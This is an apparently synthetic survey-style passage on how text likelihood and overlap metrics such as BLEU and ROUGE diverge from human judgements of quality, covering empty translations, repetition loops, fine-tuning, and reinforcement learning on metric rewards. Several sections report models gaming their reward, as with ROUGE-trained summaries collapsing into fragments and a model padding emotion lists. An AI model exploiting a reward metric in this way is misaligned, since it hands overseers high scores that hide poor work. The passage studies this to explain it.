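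Perplexity on human text measures how well a model predicts what people write. Researchers also compute the probability of a text that a model wrote itself and treat a high value as a sign of quality. These are different measurements, so evidence for one doesn't support the other. Lightning AI's *Perplexity*, a guide to the company's measurement software, calls perplexity unsuitable for evaluating generated text or translations.

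### What the loss rewards

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each token. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", people write "mat" 70% of the time and "floor" 30% of the time. A model that gives these words 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76, because "floor" costs it so much when it does occur. In general,

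average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where p stands for the human frequencies and q for the model's probabilities. H, the entropy, is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which no model can remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones, and it is zero only when they are identical.

A model trained perfectly to predict the next token would write what people write, in the same proportions, including mistakes and spam. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On the web, for example, a question may be followed by another question instead of an answer.

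The loss also weights every token equally. Suppose two models are scored on the sentence "The new drug did not reduce the risk of stroke" from the previous section. One gives "not" a probability of 0.05 because it strongly predicts "reduce" after "did". The other gives "drug" a probability of 0.05 because it strongly predicts "medicine". Either token adds 3.0 to the loss. If the models assign the same probabilities to all the other tokens, their losses are identical, although the first will usually write that the drug worked and the second will write a correct sentence with a different noun. Getting negation right lowers the loss, but no more than getting a noun right, and most texts contain far more nouns than negations.

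At this stage of training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of a human text, even where it would have chosen different ones. Training therefore never scores a sentence the model has written. When the model later writes on its own, it continues from its own words, and one odd choice can lead to a context unlike anything in the training text.

### Empty translations

Training raises the probability of human text, so one obvious way to generate text is to search for the most probable text. But long texts have low probabilities, even when every token is a good choice.

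Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of the 20 tokens in a translation, counting the marker that ends the text. The model is confident, with a perplexity of 1.25, but the probability of the whole translation is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. If the model also gives a probability of 0.02 to ending the text immediately, an empty translation, which consists of the end marker alone, is more probable than the full one.

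This flaw barely changes the loss. Moving 2% of the probability to the end marker raises the loss on the first token by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. Averaged over 20 tokens, that adds 0.001 to a loss of about 0.22. A program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would leave about one sentence in 50 untranslated. A search for the most probable text would return an empty translation whenever no other translation had a probability above 0.02.

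Translation systems of the 2010s searched for probable text, but imperfectly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can check them all. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the n most probable partial translations, extends each one with every possible token, and keeps the n most probable results.

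Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If a partial translation is already less probable than some complete one, it can never catch up, and the program can drop it. The method is too slow for practical use, but it let them find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences:

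| Search method | BLEU (× 100) | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. BLEU may not reliably measure small differences in quality, but an empty translation is clearly a failure even without human ratings.

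*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, names the two kinds of failure here. A search error occurs when the program misses the highest-scoring translation, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. In this experiment, search errors hid the model errors. Beam search gave usable translations because it failed to find the empty ones, and widening the beam beyond 10 lowered BLEU because the translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers therefore need to evaluate a model separately from the search they use with it.

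A larger, highly tuned model reduced the problem, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. With the original model, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. This is expected because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 60-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0000015, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.00001 is more probable. Banning empty translations didn't help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, many were only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length.

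A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens. In the example above, the full translation then scores higher than the empty one, at −0.22 against −3.9. Stahlberg and Byrne tried this on roughly half of the test set, where it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, while ordinary beam search scored 37.0. They conclude that length normalisation corrects the length without fixing the model, but the remaining gap of 0.6 BLEU is too small to be much evidence of how readers would rate the translations. Their stronger objection is that the division has no justification in probability theory, since it replaces the quantity the model learned with another one.

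### Repetitive text

A translator has to cover what the source says, but someone continuing a story can write almost anything. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They then measured the perplexity of each method's output under the same model:

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repetition loop |
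|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, n = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A loop here is a phrase that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of a passage. After an opening about scientists who discover a herd of unicorns, beam search repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. Wider beams produced fewer loops, but mainly because the passages were shorter. At widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 wrote nothing after the opening, a result much like the empty translations.

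A better search would not have helped, because the human text was far less probable per token than the text beam search had already found. The loops also sustain themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, and this held for most phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones.

Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable series of 20 tosses is all heads, yet almost 99% of series contain at least one tail. In the same way, a text made only of the most predictable words is unlike what people write. Holtzman and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people avoid stating the obvious, and they doubted that larger models with the same per-word training would solve the problem. This doubt was a conjecture, and their experiments used only GPT-2.

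Random sampling fails differently, because the model spreads a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and some of them get sampled over a long text. If 2% of the probability at each step belongs to such tokens, a 200-token passage has a 98% chance of including at least one. Here too the problem barely increases the loss, adding only about 0.02 per token.

Nucleus sampling cuts off this tail. At each step, it samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, such as 0.95. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur there. They also trace some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck, a limit on which sets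 of probabilities a model's final layer can express. These errors come from the model's design rather than from the loss or the search.

Other researchers changed the training. Unlikelihood training adds a second term to the loss at each step t:

Lₜ = −ln P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − α · Σ ln(1 − P(c | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The sum runs over tokens c that the developer wants to discourage, such as ones that have already occurred, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues for such changes because a new sampling method does not change the model's probabilities, and because sampling gave poor results on tasks where the input largely determines the output. The extra term still works on one token at a time, so it makes repetition less likely but does not measure the quality of the whole text.

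### Human ratings of probable and improbable text

Holtzman and colleagues measured repetition, which is only one way for a text to be bad. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The probabilities of the continuations varied widely.

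Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell. For one opening, about a company's phone menu, the continuation at −229 was gibberish, the one at −86 was reasonable, and the one at −23 mostly copied the opening. The continuations were 30 tokens long, so the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text, which makes it less predictable than text at the turning point, though the two studies used different passages. With only 100 continuations, the location of the peak is uncertain, but the drop in ratings at the highest log probabilities fits both the loops and the empty translations.

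Texts beyond the turning point made up less than 0.5% of GPT-2's random output, so a researcher who checked likelihood against ratings on an ordinary random sample would see almost none of them and might conclude that more probable text is better. But a search for maximum probability leads directly to such texts. The first section described this difference between a predictor and a target.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether likelihood is a good target below the turning point, using a method that favoured probable continuations but rejected any above it. The method still did poorly against those that adjust probabilities one token at a time. Among those, nucleus sampling gave the best-rated text when the researchers put quality ahead of variety. So although quality did rise with likelihood below the turning point, the relationship was too weak to be the basis for a good generator.

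### Validation loss and preference during fine-tuning

Developers usually begin turning a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example answers. They often use the same next-token loss and hold back some of the examples to compute a validation loss. A rise in validation loss normally means the model is overfitting, or memorising its training examples and getting worse at predicting new ones, so the standard advice is to stop training at that point.

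Stopping training at the first sign of overfitting would have given OpenAI a worse assistant. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts to make the first stage of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model began to overfit, as measured by validation loss, after one pass through the data. They trained it for 16 passes anyway, because further passes kept improving both human preference ratings and the scores from a reward model. They used the reward model's score, not the loss, to choose the final version.

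One likely reason is that there are many good answers to a prompt and the validation set contains only one. Repeated training makes the model more confident in its own way of answering. If the probability of a word in the held-out answer drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the loss on that word rises by 1.4, but the word the model writes instead may be just as good. Readers notice nothing wrong because they see only what the model wrote.

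Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *LIMA* when they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the responses, so they used 50 held-out prompts to pick a version by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data. They later studied the mismatch more closely, but ChatGPT graded the responses, so that study is weaker evidence about human judgment than the InstructGPT result.

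In the best-known InstructGPT result, OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model was much better at predicting web text, but it had no training in answering requests. The result held even when OpenAI put examples of the desired behaviour in GPT-3's prompt. Most test prompts came from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models, which could have favoured InstructGPT, but the results barely changed on prompts that people had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had played no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

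The models in this comparison differ in more than their loss, because the small model was fine-tuned on example answers and also trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. But fine-tuning on the example answers alone, with the ordinary next-token loss, produced answers that the contractors liked better than GPT-3's. *LIMA* is stronger evidence that the next-token loss can work well. Zhou and colleagues used no reinforcement learning or preference data, yet people found their model's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of comparisons. Their model also beat one of the same size that had been fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

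*LIMA*'s advantage came from the choice of text. The researchers took highly rated answers from question-and-answer sites, filtered them for length and style, and wrote 200 more themselves. When a loss rewards imitation, the quality of a model's writing depends heavily on the text it imitates. A low loss on poorly chosen text is therefore little evidence of good writing, and even among models trained on good text, the one with the lowest loss may not write best.

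### The Meena correlation

The strongest evidence in favour of perplexity comes from Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people hold about 100 conversations with each of several versions of Meena. Crowdworkers then marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers included the second question because bland replies pass the first. In a related test, a program answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and its replies made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot.

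The rating for a chatbot was the average of its two percentages. Across versions of Meena, R² between this rating and perplexity was 0.93, and versions that predicted human conversation better tended to receive higher ratings. The researchers were surprised, because earlier studies had found that metrics such as BLEU correlated poorly with ratings of dialogue.

This result is compatible with the failures above because Adiwardana and colleagues computed perplexity on replies that people had written. They did not show that Meena's most probable replies were its best, which is the assumption that failed for GPT-2 and for translation. A model can learn a great deal about conversation by predicting it and still write badly if a search selects its most probable output.

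The contrast with InstructGPT and *LIMA* has more to do with which models the researchers compared. The versions of Meena all did the same task and differed in how well they had learned it. Raters judged little beyond whether replies were sensible and relevant, and better prediction of ordinary conversation should help with both. Every version of a large model during fine-tuning already writes sensible sentences, and the remaining differences in loss partly reflect how confidently each version predicts particular wordings. GPT-3 and InstructGPT differed in what they had learned to do, which loss on web text doesn't measure.

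Even for Meena, perplexity didn't measure everything that raters noticed. The best version trained only on next-token prediction scored 72%, compared with 86% for people. Adding a filter for replies and tuning how the program picked tokens raised its score to 79%, although neither change makes a model better at predicting what people write.

### Likelihood as a quality signal since 2025

Most of these experiments used models that are now long outdated, but newer work finds some of the same mismatches. *The Benefits of Being Uncertain* (Pistotti, Witbrock and colleagues, 2025) studied NLLB, a multilingual translation model. NLLB was consistently more confident in its own translations, which were often literal, than in varied, high-quality human translations. Grading translations by its confidence would therefore tend to mark down good human work. Pistotti and colleagues still found perplexity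 somewhat useful as a quality signal that takes little compute, especially for languages with little training data. This may be because translations into those languages vary more in quality, so a crude signal is enough to identify the bad ones.

In WMT's 2025 competition, a metric based on likelihood ranked low. Research on the question continues: Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a guide to the 2026 conference in Budapest, lists a paper by Antonín Otmar and Ondřej Bojar called *How many raters do we need to recognize a bad translation via perplexity?*

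Likelihood is easier to interpret when two texts are nearly identical. The grammar test BLiMP pairs a correct sentence with one containing an error. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) uses the standard scoring, which counts a pair as right if the model gives the correct sentence lower perplexity. Topic and style are the same within a pair, so most of the difference in perplexity should come from the error.

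When texts differ in style, perplexity can reflect how familiar the style is to the model rather than how good the text is. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares the perplexity of texts in standard American English with that of versions in other varieties of English and versions with random typing errors. On one dataset, African American English raised perplexity 3.1-fold, as much as swapping characters at random with a probability of 5%. Singapore English raised it 4.9-fold, while dropping characters at the same rate raised it 3.5-fold. A reader who knows Singapore English could easily tell it from text with missing letters, but a perplexity threshold would discard the Singapore English first.

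## Training a model to raise its BLEU or ROUGE score

Next-token training never scores a sentence the model wrote. From about 2015, researchers tried to fix this by training models to raise the scores already used to evaluate them. The model writes a whole translation or summary, a program computes its BLEU or ROUGE score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

### Why researchers moved to whole outputs

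Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) argue in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that next-token training doesn't reflect BLEU and doesn't teach the model to rank imperfect outputs. A translation with one clumsy word should be more probable than gibberish, but the training data contains neither.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) make a similar case for summaries in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They point to exposure bias, in which errors build up as a model continues its own text. They also object that the token-level loss treats any departure from the reference as an error, while ROUGE allows a little more freedom.

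Training on whole outputs removes the mismatch between training and evaluation, because the model learns from its own text and is trained to raise the same score that researchers report. But ordinary training can't use BLEU or ROUGE directly, because it relies on computing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. A tiny change usually leaves every word of the output the same, so the score doesn't change. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem.

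### The policy-gradient update

The aim is to raise the model's expected score,

J = Σ P(y | x) · r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y for the input x, and r(y) is the BLEU or ROUGE score of y. Only P depends on the model's parameters. The slope of P equals P times the slope of ln P, so the slope of J is the average of r(y) times the slope of ln P(y | x), taken over outputs that the model itself would write. A program can estimate that average by sampling outputs, and it never needs the slope of BLEU. Each update has four steps:

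1. Sample an output yˢ from the model, token by token, according to its probabilities.
2. Compute the score r(yˢ) against the reference.
3. Subtract a baseline b, which is an estimate of how well the model usually does on this input. The difference is the advantage.
4. Change the parameters to lower the loss L = −(r(yˢ) − b) · Σ ln P(yˢₜ | yˢ₁ … yˢₜ₋₁, x).

Step 4 uses the same sum as in next-token training, except that the model wrote the text. Every token in the output becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

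BLEU and ROUGE are never negative, so without subtracting a baseline from the score, training would make even bad samples more likely. The updates would be much noisier, though their average over many samples would be the same. Paulus and colleagues use the score of the model's greedy output as the baseline, and Wu and colleagues use the mean score of 15 samples. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer method that samples a group of outputs (eight in this case), subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

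In the invented drug example from the section on word overlap, the reference was "The new drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients". Suppose the greedy output is the correct paraphrase, which scores 0.38 on ROUGE-1, and the sampled output is the near-copy without "not", which scores 0.92. The advantage is 0.54, so the update makes every token in the false sentence more probable.

Take the token after "The new drug did". A model turns a raw number for each token into a probability. In a simplified update that acts directly on these numbers, the sampled token's number rises by the advantage times (1 − p), and every other token's number falls by the advantage times its own p. (Real updates are far smaller.)

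| Next token | Probability before | Change in raw number | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.60 | −0.32 | 0.45 |
| reduce | 0.30 | +0.38 | 0.45 |
| lower | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

If the greedy output had instead matched the reference exactly and scored 1, the advantage would have been −0.08, and the update would have slightly lowered the probability of the near-copy. A sentence missing one "the" would have received the same small penalty.

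### Google's 2016 translation system

Wu and colleagues trained their models on next-token prediction until the models stopped improving, then added reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant that pools all sequences of one to four tokens, computes precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. To stabilize training, they also kept the next-token objective, with a weight of 0.017.

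Reinforcement learning raised average BLEU (× 100) from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the development data, but the test score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. It also reduced the bias towards short translations described in the previous section. Before reinforcement learning, adding length normalisation and a penalty for untranslated source words raised English-to-French BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 31.4. Afterwards, the same additions raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2, because the model had already learned to cover the whole sentence.

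To find out whether readers noticed any improvement, Wu and colleagues combined eight English-to-French models of each kind and had people fluent in both languages rate 500 examples. The raters saw four translations of each sentence side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| Translation | BLEU (× 100) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
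| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The sample of 500 may have been too small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. Either of the first two could explain the result even if BLEU were an excellent measure.

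The table gives some support to the idea that the gain was too small. Moving from the phrase-based system to the first neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 to the human score. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would add only 0.14. This also fits Mathur and colleagues' finding that small BLEU gains are often not real improvements. So Google's experiment is evidence that readers gained little, but it doesn't show that training on BLEU made translations worse. The result led Google to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

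### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues found clear harm. They trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the next-token loss, then continued training it in two ways. One version used only the policy-gradient loss, with ROUGE-L as the reward. The other used a mixed objective:

L = γ · L(reward) + (1 − γ) · L(next token), with γ = 0.9984

The value of γ makes the next-token loss look negligible, but γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

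For each of 100 random test articles, crowdworkers saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

| Training | ROUGE-1 (× 100) | ROUGE-2 (× 100) | ROUGE-L (× 100) | Readability | Relevance |
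|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. *SummEval* found that crowdworkers can be unreliable judges of summaries, but a 2.6-point drop in readability is probably too large to be noise. The mixed model's lead of about 0.3 points over next-token training is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

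The usual fault was a run of short, broken sentences at the end. One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix. The ROUGE-trained model's summary began well but broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the summary from next-token training and 44.0 for the mixed model's. The mixed model's summary read better but was also wrong, because it described Button as somebody's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

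The formula for ROUGE-L suggests why fragments can raise the score. Paulus and colleagues used a version that combines precision and recall. If an output of *a* words and a reference of *b* words share *m* words in the same order, the score is 2*m*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose the output has 50 words, the reference has 53 and they share 20, for a score of 0.388. Adding a word that extends the match raises the score to 0.404, while adding one that doesn't lowers it only to 0.385. In this example, adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is better than about one in five. Words such as "in" and "the" may often be that likely to match, whether or not they form a sentence.

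Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, saw the same decay with a different model. Its ROUGE-trained summaries often opened reasonably and drifted into meaningless text as they got longer. The researchers also tried rewards that combined ROUGE-L with two scores from a question-answering program, which measured how well the program could answer questions about the article from the summary alone. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles:

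| Reward added to the baseline model | ROUGE-2 (× 100) | ROUGE-L (× 100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 18.06 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, weights fitted to human ratings | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by more than 4 points but lowered ROUGE-2, a drop that a developer tracking only ROUGE-L would have missed. The model matched more words in the right order but fewer pairs of neighbouring words, which is consistent with isolated words scattered through broken sentences.

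Readability also fell as ROUGE-L's share of the reward grew. That share was about 23% in the fitted combination and a third in the equally weighted one. Scialom and colleagues attribute the equally weighted version's lower readability to ROUGE-L's larger share.

### Translations tuned on paraphrased references

Developers can also overfit to BLEU without reinforcement learning, by keeping whatever raises the score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with two versions of an English-to-German system, one developed to raise BLEU on ordinary references and the other to raise it on paraphrased references. Ordinary references favour literal translations because human translators often follow the word order and phrasing of the source, so the researchers had linguists paraphrase the references as much as possible.

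Both systems used the same kinds of component. For each version, the researchers decided which components to keep and set the weights of 23 model scores that picked the best of 50 candidate translations. Professional linguists then compared the results on 1,000 sentences that had played no part in the tuning:

| | Tuned on ordinary references | Tuned on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary references (× 100) | 45.0 | 39.8 |
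| BLEU, paraphrases (× 100) | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality, 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer following the usual practice would have rejected the better system because it scored 5.2 BLEU points lower. This result is stronger evidence against BLEU as a target than Google's experiment, because the human scores moved clearly in the opposite direction. It also shows that BLEU's formula is only part of the problem, since both systems used the same formula and only the references differed. The experiment covered only one language pair.

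The system tuned on ordinary references translated "You have to tip your cap" as an instruction to tilt a cap, while the system tuned on paraphrased references used the German idiom for raising one's hat. Literal translation was sometimes better. For "supported such a run", the paraphrase-tuned system chose a word for a rush of people.

Averaging the predictions of four models raised BLEU on ordinary references from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered it on the paraphrases from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that averaging favours common wording on which all the models agree. They found that the phrases that contributed most to the higher score on ordinary references were stock phrases, such as the German for "he said that". The phrases that contributed most to the better score on the paraphrases were rarer and more informative, such as the German for "people died".

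### The token-level loss as a safeguard

Stock phrases, source-like word order and extra common words raise overlap because they are likely to occur in a reference whatever the content, but they do little for readers. A model trained to raise BLEU or ROUGE learns them quickly because they raise the score on almost every input, whereas choosing the right facts takes a different decision each time.

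The next-token loss penalizes some of these tricks. To write "In. And." at the end of a summary, a model has to move probability away from the words people would write there, which raises its loss on human summaries. Paulus and colleagues added the loss because they expected a measure of how natural the language is to make up for what ROUGE doesn't measure. The combination works because each signal penalizes a fault that the other does not. ROUGE penalizes stopping early, and the next-token loss penalizes fragments. Neither gives much protection against literal translation or a missing "not".

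Training on a mix of two losses doesn't guarantee readable text. Scialom and colleagues describe all their reinforcement learning runs as using a mixed objective, yet their ROUGE model scored 2.14 for readability. Much depends on how the two losses are weighted.

Later work more often uses a KL penalty, which anchors the model to its starting version instead of to human text. In the version that Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, describe, the reward at each token becomes

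r − β · (ln P(token) − ln P₀(token))

where P₀ is the starting model's probability and β sets the strength. A token that has gone from 0.001 to 0.5 costs 6.2β. The researchers tested the penalty on a model that continued film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Removing it raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.84, but perplexity rose from 33.8 to 41.9, a sign of less natural text.

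A KL penalty is less useful when the model it anchors to is bad at the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues also trained models to write sentences from lists of words and from tables, using rewards that included overlap metrics. The starting model was poor at both tasks, and the trained model learned to repeat pieces of its input. The problem was reduced by first fine-tuning on human examples and then anchoring to the fine-tuned model.

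### Overlap rewards in 2025 and 2026

Most developers have moved to learned metrics, reward models and model judges. When Ramamurthy and colleagues compared a reward model with METEOR, an overlap metric, people chose the reward model's results 682 times and METEOR's 587 times. For translation, *SSR-Zero* (2025) has the model score its own output out of 100, and its strongest version adds the learned metric COMET. For long-form writing, *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares rewards based on a judge's overall scores, on detailed marking criteria and on head-to-head comparisons.

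Feng and colleagues still use BLEU, mostly alongside a learned metric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate with BLEU, with COMETKiwi (a learned metric that needs no reference) or with the sum of the two. These are the English-to-Chinese results, with XCOMET, another learned metric, as an extra check:

| Reward | BLEU (× 100) | COMETKiwi (× 100) | XCOMET (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
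| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU alone barely changed scores on the learned metrics, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, and lowered both for Chinese-to-English translation. It also made translations more literal. Training on the sum kept the BLEU gain and most of the improvement on the learned metrics. But the study has no human ratings, and because XCOMET is related to COMETKiwi, XCOMET scores may be too high for models trained on COMETKiwi.

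Rewarding simple word matches still encourages padding. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions a person shows, rewarding it for matching the words in a reference list. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and might match, and the model produced long lists of emotions. The researchers added length penalties, one of which halves the reward when the list is twice as long as the reference. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 summaries to check for similar stuffing with topic words. They found none, which they credit partly to a length penalty.

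The best case for overlap rewards comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used BLEU to train general chatbots. The paper first tested how well BLEU predicted people's preferences in Chatbot Arena conversations. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU matched people's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and roughly 76% to 78% for two reward models. BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on the references, dropping to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

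They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts and tested it on four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge. Its average score rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with a reward model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same references gave 40.0, and random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain came from BLEU and not just the training procedure.

Two raters compared the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions on 120 examples. One rated the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%, preferring the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%. Both raters were co-authors, though they had seen no outputs beforehand. The test is too small to establish that the two versions are equally good, but it showed nothing like the collapse in readability that Paulus and colleagues found.

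Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. A model that already writes fluently has less to gain from scattering common words, and a reference from a strong chatbot is a good example of the answers users want. The amount of training may matter as much. The model went through its 5,000 prompts only once, and the researchers did not fully explore the effects of longer training.

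## Metrics trained on human ratings

BLEU gives no credit for a good synonym, even when it is used as a training signal. By the late 2010s, researchers were replacing fixed formulas such as BLEU with neural networks trained to predict people's ratings of earlier texts.

### How BLEURT and COMET work

Human ratings are scarce. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, had only 5,360 rated translations to learn from for the earliest of the three WMT competitions they tested on. They therefore started from BERT, a Google language model that had already learned a good deal about English by filling in missing words. BERT turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent what words mean in context. BLEURT learns to score a text in three steps:

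1. BERT takes the reference and the output together and produces one vector, v, for the pair.
2. A final layer multiplies each number in v by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The score is w · v + b.
3. The program compares the score with the human rating and adjusts w, b and BERT itself to reduce the average squared difference.

The developers never specify how much a wrong date should cost compared with a clumsy phrase. The network learns that from the ratings.

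A network trained on a few thousand ratings may fail on texts unlike the rated ones. Translation systems keep improving, so ratings from 2015 may be little help in telling apart the best systems of 2019. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a training stage before the one that uses ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions by replacing words, deleting words, or translating the passage into another language and back. They then trained BERT to predict several things that a program can compute about each pair of original and altered passages, including the pair's BLEU and ROUGE scores and whether one text implied or contradicted the other. The contradiction task is relevant to errors like the missing "not" in the drug example.

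COMET also takes the source text as input. Lavie and colleagues describe COMET-22 as a network that computes vectors for the source, the translation and the reference and combines them into a score. Its developers trained it mainly on slider ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. A related metric, COMETKiwi, needs no reference, so it can score translations of texts that no person has translated. MetricX-25 uses a 12-billion-parameter language model trained on both slider ratings and MQM error tallies. The two rating methods give different numbers to the same translation, so each training example is labeled with its type of score.

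BERTScore and YiSi-1 fall between metrics that count matching words and metrics trained on human ratings. They use a language model's vectors to match words with similar meanings, then add up the matches with a fixed formula, without any training on ratings.

### What learned metrics catch

Sellam and colleagues compared these approaches on single sentences from the 2017 competition, averaged over seven languages translated into English:

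| Metric | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, computed per sentence | 0.324 | 0.475 |
| BERTScore, best version | 0.580 | 0.768 |
| BLEURT without the warm-up | 0.598 | 0.792 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.818 |

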